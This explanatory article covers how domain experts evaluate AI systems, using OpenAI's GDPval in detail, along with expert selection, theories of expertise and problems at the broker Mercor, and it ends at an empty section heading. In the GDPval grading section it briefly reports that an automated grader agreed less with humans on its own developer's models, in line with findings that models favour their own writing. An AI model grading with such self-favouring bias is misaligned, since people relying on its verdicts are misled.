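# Domain experts as evaluators of AI systems: choosing them, recording their judgements, and checking what only they know

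## What domain experts do when they judge AI systems

A domain expert is someone whose training or work in a field lets them judge output in that field better than a layperson can. Companies that build AI systems, and researchers who test them, hire physicians, lawyers, accountants, engineers and other specialists to judge AI-generated work such as discharge summaries, contract clauses, sales forecasts and drawings of machine parts. The expert examines the output and gives a score, a pass or fail, or a preference for one piece of work over another. Verdicts from hundreds of tasks are combined into the figures that developers publish when they release a model.

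A judgement is one expert's verdict on one piece of output, and the rationale is the reason the expert gives for it. A careful evaluator records who made each judgement, on what material, under which instructions, with what verdict and what rationale. Most people who use the result see very little of that record, and few of them could redo the judging even if they saw all of it. An outsider is someone who has to rely on the evaluation without sharing the expert's knowledge, such as a hospital that wants to buy a transcription tool, a regulator, an auditor or the reader of a press release.

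### Why professional work needs expert judges

Older tests of AI systems resemble school exams. Each question has one right answer, and a program compares the model's answers with the key. MMLU, a 2020 test of undergraduate-level knowledge, worked this way. By autumn 2024 leading models were already scoring close to full marks on several such tests, as the news outlet Transformer reported in *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*.

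Much professional work has no answer key. Two competent lawyers will draft the same clause differently, and both drafts may serve the client, while a third that reads just as well leaves the client exposed. Nobody can list every acceptable version in advance for a program to compare with the model's draft, so somebody has to read the draft.

Lay raters would be cheaper, but they mostly see whether a memo is fluent, tidy and confident. If a memo on dismissing an employee gives a notice period that the legislature changed last year, a reader who knows no employment law has no reason to question it. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions written to resist a web search, provides some evidence of the size of the gap. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs AI benchmarks, reports in the notes on other tests on its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page that experts with PhDs get 65% of the 198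 hardest questions right, while skilled non-experts get 34%, even with web access. This evidence is indirect, since the test involves answering questions rather than judging answers, but a person who cannot find the right answer with web access will probably not notice a wrong one. The experts also missed about a third of the questions, even though the questions have right answers.

### The jobs experts do

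Experts do several different jobs in an evaluation, so the number of experts alone does not show what they did. Some write the tasks, the reference answers (answers or finished pieces of work that serve as the standard), or the rubrics (lists of criteria for scoring output), and some check the tasks and rubrics that their colleagues wrote. Experts also grade the AI system's output, either by scoring it against the rubric or by making a pairwise comparison, which means deciding which of two pieces of work is better. If graders disagree, the evaluator may ask them to discuss it or bring in another expert to decide, a step known as adjudication. Finally, experts check automated graders, which are AI models that score output in an expert's place. The experts grade a sample themselves, and the evaluator counts how often the automated grades match theirs.

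Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark* divides these jobs between experts and an AI model. The company, which supplies data for training and testing AI, worked with 182 professionals in finance and law. The lawyers had law degrees, and the finance professionals had a professional charter, a master's degree or at least six years' experience. They contributed 1,100 tasks and wrote a rubric for each, with 10 to 30 criteria worth between −10 and +10 points, so that harmful advice could lower a model's score. A separate group of experts reviewed the criteria and agreed in 93.9% of cases that they were clear and valid. An AI model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then did the scoring. Scale AI justifies this by reporting that o4-mini agreed with human experts 80.2% of the time, while two human experts agreed with each other 79.6% of the time.

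The 182 professionals decided what a good answer contains, and a machine checked whether each model's answer contained it. That may be a good division of labour, but anyone who sees "182 experts" in a headline could easily think the professionals read the models' answers. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of 5,000 health conversations, likewise pairs physician-written rubrics with an AI grader when Artificial Analysis runs it.

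### Contextual knowledge

Experts judge partly from contextual knowledge, which is what they know about the situation that is not in the material being judged. For example, a technician who draws the stage plan for a touring band knows from months on the road that the drummer sings, refuses an earpiece and wants a loudspeaker in front and slightly to the left. The technician sees at once that a plan with the loudspeaker on the right is wrong. A technician from another tour could say whether the plan was legible and complete, but not whether it suited this drummer, and a concert promoter would have to take somebody's word for all of it. Such knowledge may exist only in a remembered conversation, in a patient file that the law keeps closed, or in a way of seeing that the expert cannot fully put into words. In each case the judgement is unverifiable for outsiders, because the evidence open to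 them does not allow a check. An unverifiable judgement may be entirely correct, but outsiders cannot tell it from a mistaken or lazy one.

### GDPval: the tasks and their authors

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, is a good evaluation to follow from start to finish because it used experts for nearly every job above and OpenAI described the process in detail. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how well AI models do economically valuable work before the effects appear in employment or growth statistics. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they picked the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. They counted an occupation as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by importance, frequency and relevance. The 44 occupations they chose together earn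 about $3 trillion a year and include lawyers, registered nurses, film editors, mechanical engineers and community association managers. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI released 220 of them, five per occupation, as the "gold subset", and the published scores come from those.

OpenAI required task authors to have at least four years in the occupation and a résumé that showed recognition, promotion and management responsibility. Candidates then went through a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Those accepted had an average of 14 years' experience, and their former employers included Goldman Sachs, Massachusetts General Hospital and the law firm White & Case. Every occupation had at least five qualified people.

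Five experts is a small number to represent a profession. Transformer gives the example of recreation workers. The director of a summer camp may regard running activities and renting out equipment as the heart of the job, while someone at a city community centre spends the day on room bookings and paperwork. Each could honestly call their own tasks representative. A careful interview and a background check establish that a person did the job, but they do little to show that the person's version of it is the common one.

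Each task author wrote a request, attached any files the work required and supplied a finished deliverable from actual practice. One task, shown on Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' conference poster *GDPval* (2026), asks the model to act as a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The model has to turn a document of steps and a document of screenshots into a branded PDF that explains to other concierges how to enter reservations for members' lodgings. By the task authors' estimates, which other members of the occupation checked, the median task in the gold subset takes a professional five hours and the longest takes 100.

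OpenAI's models then screened each task for obvious faults, such as a missing file or a job that would take only five minutes, and the task's author was free to ignore their comments. Human reviewers followed, with an average of five reviews per task and a minimum of three. A generalist checked the task against the project's rules, someone from the same occupation judged whether it was true to the work, and another reviewer went back and forth with the author until it passed. All of these reviews concerned the tasks and took place before any model's work reached a grader, so "five expert reviews" does not mean five opinions on each piece of AI output.

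Most reviewers had first written tasks themselves. OpenAI's researchers initially read all the tasks, picked the people whose tasks were consistently good and trained them as reviewers. The best of these became lead reviewers, who found and promoted others. This is a sensible way to get consistency, but it probably also spreads one group's idea of what a good task looks like. The experts who gave the gold tasks high marks for representativeness (4.5 out of 5 on average) were part of the same project.

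### GDPval: the grading

OpenAI brought in additional experts to do the grading. Each saw a request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, one of them the human author's. They ranked the deliverables and wrote a detailed justification of each ranking. Patwardhan and colleagues describe requirements on years of service, interviews and quizzes for the people who created tasks. They say little about the graders except that these experts worked in the relevant occupation, though the headline numbers depend on their judgements.

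Each comparison took over an hour on average. The researchers collected three attempts at each of the 220 tasks from every model and had three people grade each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or about one person's working year, and the paper covered seven models. Few organisations can spare that much grading time, which partly explains why so many evaluations use automated graders.

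Review time also limits how much time a model can save. Suppose an expert lets a model try a task once, reviews the result and does the task alone if the result falls short. Patwardhan and colleagues write the expected time as M + R + (1 − w) × H, where M is the model's working time, R the expert's review time, w the model's win rate and H the time the expert needs unaided. On the gold subset, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5, then OpenAI's best model, worked about 90 times faster than the human and had a win rate of 39%, but the formula gives a speed-up of only 1.12 times. Even a model with a win rate of 100% would make the expert roughly three and a half times faster on these numbers, because the expert would still have to review the work.

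The comparisons were meant to be blind but were only partly so. The researchers removed model names from the files but left style and content unchanged. OpenAI's models tended to use em dashes, Anthropic's Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally called itself Grok. A grader who had used these systems could often have guessed which deliverable was the machine's, and such a guess can bias the verdict for or against it, depending on what the grader thinks of AI.

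The written justifications let the researchers sort the losses by cause. Claude, Grok and Google's Gemini lost most often because they failed to follow instructions. GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting, so the researchers prompted it to turn its documents into images and look at them before submitting. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the win rate rose by five percentage points. Clearly, experts mark down an ugly document, as a client would, as well as errors of substance. Part of a GDPval score therefore reflects flaws that a careful layperson could have seen, and the headline figure does not separate that part from the rest.

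### How far the graders agreed

Patwardhan and colleagues score a judgement 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders on the same deliverable is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so if one records a tie and the other a win, that counts as half agreement. Average agreement between experts on the gold subset was 71%, compared with the 50% expected from two graders who picked a winner by tossing a coin.

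Graders from the same occupation still disagreed a good deal, even though they had the same files and took an hour or more. The task makes disagreement likely because graders chose between two whole pieces of work without a rubric score, and, as Transformer points out, they may give different weight to accuracy, looks and usefulness. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. As a model nears the human standard, the choice gets harder and the verdict depends more on who is grading.

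OpenAI also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same pairwise comparisons. It agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points below the rate between two humans. Agreement was lower on output from OpenAI's own stronger models, where a developer would most want to use the grader. This is in line with earlier findings that models favour their own writing. The researchers also set aside 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not judge them reliably, for instance when they required internet access. They offer the grader as a cheap approximation but still recommend human graders.

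The researchers also took tasks on which GPT-5's deliverable had lost to the human's and asked other experts from the occupation how bad the failure was. In about 29% of the ratings, the experts found the model's work unfit for use, including about 3% in which they found it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong in real use. In a little under half, they found it acceptable but weaker than the human's. In the remaining 23%, they disagreed with the first verdict and judged the model's work better than the human's.

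The check does not show that GPT-5's true win rate was higher than the published one, because the researchers sent only the losses back. If a fair number of verdicts are close calls, a second reading will turn some losses into wins, but it would also turn some wins into losses. The second expert worked from the same files and has no better claim to the truth than the first. If anything, the 23% understates disagreement, since the re-raters could choose "disagree with original expert grader", which suggests that they knew a colleague had already ruled against the model. The figure does show that a single expert's verdict on a single deliverable has limited reliability, since the next expert would have overturned about one in four of the losses in this sample.

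### What GDPval left out

The occupation-specific reviewer had to confirm that another member of the occupation could complete the task with the context provided. This check was meant to reject tasks that only their author could do because only the author knew the client or the office. Patwardhan and colleagues also excluded tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge (what a practised person knows but cannot fully write down), tasks that need personal data or proprietary software, and tasks that involve communication between people. The evaluation does not cover manual work either.

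These exclusions make the judgements easier to trust. If everything that matters is in the request and the files, a second nurse or lawyer can examine the same material and dispute the first one's judgement, which makes the 71% figure meaningful. The stage-plan task mentioned earlier comes from GDPval, and its prompt specifies the drummer's wishes down to the angle of the loudspeaker. On the job, the technician would have had to find all that out or would already have known it. GDPval made its judgements checkable by removing most of the contextual knowledge from the work, and its scores apply to work specified in this way. Graders rated 89% of the gold tasks as well specified by the standards of real work and only 8% as underspecified. That suggests the requests did not strike professionals as artificially detailed, although these professionals were grading tasks already selected for being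 doable from the request and files alone.

The researchers shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length on average by removing context such as where in the files to find a figure, how to approach the problem and what format the result should have. GPT-5 did worse with the shorter prompts and struggled in particular to work out what the task required. The experiment used an earlier version of the gold subset, so its win rates do not match those in the main results.

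This test gives little evidence about knowledge that is never written down, because all the missing details had been written down once. It also doesn't show how much of the drop reflects a weakness of the model and how much reflects the difficulty of working from an incomplete brief. The human deliverable used for comparison came from a professional who had known the situation from the start, and the paper reports no run in which outside human experts worked from the short prompts. Those experts would presumably have done worse with the short prompts too.

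Outsiders can inspect some of this because OpenAI released the prompts and reference files of the 220 gold tasks, after removing details that could identify the people who wrote them. The paper's list of released material does not include the graders' justifications, which would show why a particular lawyer preferred a particular memo.

### Where the scores stand in late 2026

The scores in the 2025 paper are out of date. The best model then was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work the graders rated as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reported that GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% in December 2025. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) listed GPT-5.5 at 84.9%, GPT-5.4 at 83.0%, Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.3%, all counting ties as successes. Within seven months, the best models' score on tasks of this kind had risen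 from just under half to about five in six.

After that, expert-graded scores become scarcer. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) listed a different measure among its professional evaluations, GDPval-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs on the 220 public tasks. In September, TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) noted that GDPval was missing from the launch of OpenAI's next flagship, and the evaluation tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* have no row for it. The April figure of 84.9% is the latest in OpenAI's launch announcements to compare a model with human professionals on GDPval.

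GDPval-AA keeps the tasks but replaces the judges with a panel of AI models, which compares the deliverables of different AI systems. Artificial Analysis turns the results into Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses, as in chess. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 was first with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margins of error are about 25 points either way, so these ratings don't show which of the three is best. They also have no fixed relation to the performance of human professionals. Version 2 of the test, from June, tied the scale to human work, which was rated at about 1000 according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the reference point, and the current version, 2.1, instead sets an AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. Ratings from July and November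 are therefore not comparable.

While the human anchor was in place, the two kinds of judge could be roughly compared. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 962 points on GDPval-AA in OpenAI's July table, slightly below the human level. Under the usual Elo formula, that means it lost to the professionals a little more often than it won. In OpenAI's April table, the same model matched or beat the professionals in 67.3% of comparisons. Besides using different judges, the two measures differ in that Artificial Analysis runs every model inside its own agent software and OpenAI counts a tie as a full success. Even so, a reader would draw different conclusions from the two numbers about how Gemini compares with an expert.

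*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, November 2026) also criticises GDPval, arguing that it is a mistake to choose occupations by their share of GDP because the value of advanced AI will concentrate in a few fields. Its benchmark covers eleven of them, including chip design, biology, finance and law, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model at launch scored 12%. By the end of the month, GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*).

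They also object to GDPval's handling of context, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, because every prompt contains all the detail the model needs, while in a real job much of the effort goes into finding it. In one GDPx finance task the model has to search about 2,000 files on a private equity deal, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and in law. GDPx's 12% and GDPval's 84.9% are compatible because GDPx counts tasks passed outright, while GDPval counts how often a judge likes the model's version at least as well as one professional's. Still, the gap shows how much of the 2026 success on GDPval may depend on somebody having gathered the context first. Neither test includes what a banker knows about a particular client but never wrote down, since even GDPx keeps its context in files that a second expert could open and check.

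## Choosing the experts and checking who they are

Before recruiting experts, an evaluator has to work out what knowledge the judgement requires, because the job title of the person who usually does the task is only a first guess at who should judge it. For example, when an AI system drafts a hospital discharge summary, a hospital doctor can tell whether the diagnosis and drug doses are right. The family doctor who takes over the patient is better placed to notice that the summary omits who should repeat the blood test, or when. An evaluator who hires only hospital doctors may give high scores to summaries that are accurate but hard to act on.

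The sociologists Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, call this step technical formulation. Their example comes from Cumbria in northern England, where fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident contaminated grazing land. The scientists saw a problem of radioactive isotopes, soils and vegetation, and so overlooked the sheep farmers, who knew things about managing sheep on those pastures that the scientists needed. Collins and colleagues would give this decision to practitioners of the field together with social scientists who understand how expertise works, because they don't trust politicians, lay people or the established experts to get it right alone. Few AI evaluators will go that far, but they can at least ask the people who receive a kind of work what tends to go wrong with it, and use the answers to decide whom to hire.

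### Doing the work and talking about it

Harry Collins spent 30 years studying the physicists who hunt for gravitational waves, although he had taken no physics courses since school. Crease (2007), in *Experts*, describes how Collins noticed over lunch that he was holding a seamless conversation with them. Collins said the physicists would never give him a job, but a listener would have struggled to pick out the outsider. This led him to a distinction that became part of the "periodic table" of expertises in Collins and Evans's *Rethinking Expertise*. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field. Interactional expertise is the ability to talk about that work competently without being able to do it, and people acquire it through long contact with those who can.

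Collins's group at Cardiff tested the idea with an imitation game. A judge asks a full expert and someone with only interactional expertise open-ended questions, and tries to tell which is which. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) describes the best-known experiment, in which judges could not distinguish colour-blind people from people who see colour. The researchers attribute this to colour-blind people having spent their whole lives among others who talk about colour. Few impostors have had that much practice, so the result does not suggest that a complete stranger to medicine could pass as a surgeon, though someone who has sold surgical instruments for twenty years might, at least in conversation.

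Only people who have done a job can be expected to notice that a plan which reads well would fail in practice because a step takes longer than the plan allows or needs a tool that nobody has on site. Interactional experts can judge other things well, such as whether a memo uses the field's terms correctly and represents its views fairly. Collins and colleagues cite the dispute over antiretroviral drugs in South Africa, where President Thabo Mbeki justified holding back the drugs by pointing to a scientific controversy. A social scientist who knew the HIV research of the late 1990s could have shown that the controversy was not real, without having run a drug trial. Modest knowledge is enough to recognise the worst output, so an evaluator can save experts' time by having cheaper reviewers reject it first.

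The line between the two abilities is least clear for people who review others' work, which is the case that matters most here. Collins and colleagues admit that they don't know how to classify peer reviewers, who mostly have interactional expertise in the work they review yet plainly contribute to the field. A lawyer who grades an AI system's memo on somebody else's specialty is in much the same position. The critic who reviewed the book for American Scientist also objected that the scheme makes sense when one specialty is clearly relevant but works less well when several compete. The discharge summary is a small example of that problem. A cautious evaluator would include on each panel some judges who have done the task themselves in the last few years, and would give the others only the criteria that careful reading can settle.

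### When experience makes judgement reliable

Long experience doesn't guarantee good judgement. Daniel Kahneman had studied the errors of confident professionals, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. They expected to disagree about expert intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition develops under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that the signs an expert can observe are reliably connected with what happens next, and the expert must have the chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

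Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers disagreed about experts because they studied different ones. Researchers who found experts impressive had studied static subjects such as physics, while those who found them poor had studied human behaviour, as in clinical psychology. In Kahneman and Klein's summary, Shanteau found real expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, accountants and insurance analysts, among others, and poor performance in stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists.

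Short-range weather forecasting meets both conditions. The weather follows regular patterns from one day to the next, and forecasters find out within hours whether they were right. If an AI system writes tomorrow's forecast, an experienced forecaster's judgement of it deserves weight even when they can't fully explain their reasons. This has limits even within the field, because forecasters predict routine temperature and rainfall better than hail.

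Auditing meets the conditions in part. Auditors who are good with "hard" data, such as receivables (the money customers owe a firm), may do much less well with "soft" data, such as signs of fraud. Feedback is probably one reason, because an unpaid bill shows up within months, whereas a missed fraud may stay hidden for years. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill fractionated expertise and regard it as the rule in professional life. An evaluator who asks auditors to grade AI-written audit files should score the work on hard and soft data separately and trust the auditors more on the receivables.

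Long-range political forecasting does not meet these conditions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed political experts' forecasts for about fifteen years and found that they predicted distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the environment and consider the task impossible. If an AI system writes a ten-year outlook for a country, political scientists can check what it says about the country's history and constitution. Their opinion on whether the forecast will come true adds very little, even if they all agree.

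Much of the work in AI evaluations is somewhere between these cases. A lawyer who drafts a contract clause may never learn whether it holds, because it is tested only if the parties dispute it. But the lawyer can often defend a verdict by pointing to a statute that another lawyer can look up. Kahneman and Klein's conditions concern intuition, so they matter less for such a verdict. They matter most when the expert has no such argument to offer, which is also when outsiders find the judgement hardest to check.

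An expert's confidence is no substitute for checking their accuracy. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Figures from the training school then showed that the assessments had negligible predictive value, but he still felt just as certain about each new case. An evaluator who gives extra weight to the judges who sound most certain may therefore favour the wrong people.

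### Evidence of expertise, and how much of it

A licence is the easiest evidence to check, since many regulators publish a register. It shows that a person passed the examinations and hasn't been struck off, but a licensed physician may not have treated a child for twenty years. Years of practice are better evidence of exposure to real cases, as long as the work gave feedback. Publications are good evidence in research fields but poor in nursing or site engineering, where excellent practitioners may never publish. GDPval relied mainly on years of experience, résumés and interviews.

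Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, define expertise partly by superior and reproducible performance, whereas some researchers accept credentials, reputation or peer nominations. Testing an evaluator's performance requires test cases, which are hard to build without an answer key. Old cases can help if the answer has since become known, for example a scan that a biopsy later explained or a clause that a court later interpreted.

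Another test, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers, is to show a candidate the same piece of work twice, some weeks apart, and see whether the verdict holds. Kahneman and Klein report that people who judge the same information on separate occasions often reach different conclusions, and they describe a study that shows how this reduces accuracy. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from the results of a personality test. He built a simple statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test's scales, then tried the models on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, apparently because they weighed the scales the same way every time. A candidate who does badly on a repeat test is unlikely to give useful verdicts on other work, but passing doesn't show that an expert is right, since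 someone can be consistently wrong.

The number of experts should depend on how much they differ. Suppose some lawyers are stricter than others, so that the pass rates they would give the same set of memos have a standard deviation of s percentage points. The average of k lawyers is then off by about s/√k points because of who happened to be on the panel. If s is 10, a panel of five has a typical error of about 4.5 points and a panel of 20 has one of about 2.2. Giving each lawyer more memos doesn't reduce this error, because a strict lawyer is strict about all of them. The error partly cancels when the same lawyers grade two competing models, so a panel large enough to rank the models can be too small to support a claim that one of them "passes 80% of the time". Nobody knows s in advance, but a pilot in which several experts grade the same work is a practical way to estimate it.

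### The market for experts

AI laboratories hire many of their experts through intermediaries. The best known is Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023 that recruits professionals as contractors to train and evaluate AI models. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at $20 billion in November 2026, twice the figure of October 2025, and that its annualised revenue had passed $2 billion by June. Recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for a specialist in condensed matter physics and $120 for a software engineer, according to Bloomberg figures in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* puts average pay at $111 an hour at Mercor, compared with $31 for AI trainers in general.

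It is harder to find out how many experts there are. Riley reports that Mercor's network has more than 5 million "domain experts". But Forbes' *Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026) gives the number Mercor has recruited as 50,000, and its chief executive, Brendan Foody, has spoken of over 100,000. Mercor's acceptance rate may partly explain the difference. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* cites the company's claim that it accepts only 1% to 2% of its talent pool, which would be 50,000 to 100,000 of 5 million people, so the largest figure probably counts everybody who signed up. When a press release gives such a number, it is worth asking how many of those people ever judged anything.

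Applicants are first interviewed by an AI. Bianet says the interviewing avatars assess technical depth and also measure filler words, pace and cadence. Such an interview relies on talk, and in the imitation game talk failed to separate people who could do a thing from people who had only heard a lot about it. The Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by Mint, reported that Mercor asks a small percentage of applicants to share their screens. Foody says that demand from the laboratories is three to four times what the company can supply, which gives any broker in this position a commercial reason not to be too strict.

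The same market makes independence difficult. Weinberg and Hornstein report in *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that, according to its financial documents, Mercor depends heavily on revenue from the companies that build AI models. Mercor now builds custom benchmarks that help other businesses decide whether to trust an AI agent with a job, so it will be helping buyers judge products made by its largest customers. There is no evidence that this has biased a result, but a buyer who commissions such a benchmark should know about it.

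Individual judges may also have an interest in the result, because they want the project to continue or fear that the model will take their job. Contractors on OpenAI projects are not allowed to speak to the press, so outsiders can't ask them about this. Requiring full independence would exclude many of the physicians who know most about medical AI, because they have often advised the companies that make it. A workable minimum is to pay the same fee whatever the verdict, hide the developer's name from the judges, and publish who chose them, who paid them and whether the developer could drop a judge or a result.

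### False identities and the price of checking

In April 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts sentenced Kejia Wang, of New Jersey, to nine years in prison. Prosecutors said he had led a scheme that placed North Korean IT workers in jobs at more than 100 American companies (Gerut, 2026, *North Korean IT workers are stealing remote jobs and raking in billions*). Companies that broker experts also hire remotely, and on a much larger scale. Multiple unnamed sources told Forbes that Mercor employees suspected North Korean operatives of having worked for the company, using stolen credentials to pass its identity checks.

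Some impostors are competent, so the quality of their work may not give them away. The more likely signs are practical, such as a login from a country where the expert doesn't live, a bank account in another name, or a surgeon who can't describe the hospital on the résumé. The evaluator compares a live face with an identity document, looks the name up in the professional register and rings a former employer on a number found independently. The phone call matters because someone using a real physician's stolen name and licence number will pass the register check.

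These checks leave the evaluator holding passport scans and recordings of faces. In late March 2026, hackers got into Mercor's systems through a compromised version of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source tool. Mercor confirmed a breach that may have exposed sensitive company and user data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The recruitment firm Second Talent alleges that the leaked material includes Social Security numbers, video interviews and, for some people, passports. *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* (2026), an article by the compliance vendor Captain Compliance, puts the number of people affected at more than 40,000.

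In June, after an outside investigation, Mercor (2026) said that only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, and that it had found no evidence of fraudulent use. The two accounts are closer than they sound, since 40,000 people would be less than 1% of five million. Meta paused its contracts with the company after the breach, and at least seven class-action lawsuits followed, according to Gazetteer SF's *New troubles at Mercor*.

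A leak of identity documents harms the experts and weakens the check itself, because an impostor could use a passport scan and matching video of its owner to pass it. The evaluator can reduce the risk by deleting the documents and keeping only the result, such as a note that a named employee compared the passport and licence on a given date. An auditor a year later would then have to trust the note. That seems acceptable for most evaluations, and an evaluator with higher stakes can pay a separate firm to hold the documents.

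### Relatives on the panel

Experts who use their real names may still have been chosen improperly. Former Mercor employees told Forbes that the manager of the company's Anthropic account had recruited his father and brother as "experts" and sent them hundreds of thousands of dollars in so-called bonus payments. Foody told staff, without naming the person, that an employee had embezzled company funds and been fired. Mercor told Forbes it had recovered the money and that customers had lost nothing. The former manager and Anthropic declined to comment, and Forbes's sources said Anthropic had not known of the incident.

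A former employee gave Gazetteer SF a somewhat different account, in which the project needed PhD-level expertise in computer science, the father was the only such expert the 23-year-old manager knew, and the father did most of the project. Mercor had no payroll system that could pay contractors daily, so the manager often paid through a consumer payment app and logged the sums as special bonuses. The former employee called the practice an open secret among early staff. Mercor's spokesperson said the founders were unaware of it.

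Even in this milder version, the client had a problem. The father may have been well qualified, but a client who pays for a panel and gets mostly one person's work loses the protection of a second opinion, and a manager is badly placed to reject his own father's work. According to Forbes's sources, the scheme was discovered when someone noticed that contractors on several projects had received more than Mercor billed Anthropic. Comparing payments with invoices is therefore a good check, as is a rule that whoever manages a project can't approve its experts. Experts should also declare family and business ties to the staff. These measures intrude little on privacy, since the company already holds the payment records and a declaration of ties is short.

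### Experts who let an AI do the grading

In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported for 404 Media in September that multiple contractors who help improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Some of the projects involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, the International Business Times' summary of the investigation. One contractor said that colleagues use AI all the time and regularly get caught. Mercor, which employed two of 404 Media's sources, said that its contracts prohibit the practice and that it removes anyone it confirms has done it.

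These contractors were rating ChatGPT's answers for training, but brokers also supply people for evaluation, where the damage is harder to see. If a lawyer pastes two memos into a chatbot and copies its preference, the verdict still goes on record as an experienced lawyer's. A developer who later tests an automated grader against such verdicts may find excellent agreement, better than with honest verdicts, because the test compares one AI model with another.

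Reviewers on these projects may not use AI detectors, which their guidelines call unreliable. They look instead for repetitive phrasing, heavy use of em dashes and unusually fast work. They must not tell a suspect what raised the suspicion, which makes an accusation hard to appeal. These signs are weak evidence because anybody can tell a chatbot to avoid them. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* retells a New Scientist interview in which a worker made this point and said that only careless people get caught. Honest people presumably get caught too. Dagens PS mentions a worker who lost an account and $3,000 in unpaid work over an accusation of cheating, which the worker denies.

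Companies also monitor workers' screens. Mercor requires time-tracking software, and a worker whose job was to catch cheats told New Scientist about a tool that took screenshots at random moments. The screenshots showed chatbots open in other tabs and even desktop folders whose names revealed the cheating. This check is a serious intrusion for a practising physician or lawyer, because a screenshot may capture a patient's file or a client's letter. The organisation running the evaluation then holds confidential material about people who never agreed to share it. It can avoid this by supplying a computer used only for grading, though that means paying for hardware and is somewhat less convenient.

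A simpler alternative is a short call in which a colleague picks one judgement at random and asks the expert to open the file and explain the verdict. Someone who never read the memo will struggle, and the evaluator learns nothing about the rest of the expert's life. The colleague needs to know the field well enough to follow the answer, and has to call soon after the grading, because an honest grader may also have forgotten a memo after a month.

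Some bad judgements involve no AI. Another contractor told 404 Media that they sometimes chose between answers at random and sometimes picked the worst one on purpose. The repeat test described above would expose the random choices, and later sections explain how an auditor can find odd patterns in finished records.

### Judging outside the field

Sometimes an evaluation fails because the evaluator lacks the expertise to judge the answers. In December 2024 TechCrunch reported that Google had changed its instructions to contractors who rated answers from its Gemini models. Contractors at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic had been able to skip a prompt if they lacked the expertise to judge it. Now they were told not to skip prompts that needed specialised knowledge, but to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the background. Google replied that raters also give useful feedback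 on style and format, and that their ratings don't directly change its algorithms.

Google's reply is reasonable up to a point, since a layperson can judge whether an answer is readable. But averaging a layperson's rating with a specialist's is a problem. Evaluators should be able to separate the two afterwards if they keep the raters' notes, because the notes show which scores came from raters who admitted not knowing the subject.

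When an expert skips a task, it can be a sign that the task lies outside their competence. Kahneman and Klein observe that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically refuse to judge matters outside their competence, and that people in jobs with clear feedback and direct consequences for error tend to know where their skill ends. A rule against skipping stops such experts from declining tasks they know they can't judge. Even without that rule, experts paid per task have a financial reason not to skip, so the evaluator should pay them for at least the time they spent reading a skipped task. To check whether experts are working within their competence, the evaluator should record each expert's specialty next to each judgement, along with whether the task fell within it, and report how often experts declined. These records pose little privacy risk in a large profession,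 where "paediatric nurse, nine years" identifies nobody. In a specialty with a few dozen practitioners, a similar entry may identify the expert, and the evaluator may have to publish a broader category than the one in the record.

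## Giving the judgement a form and recording it

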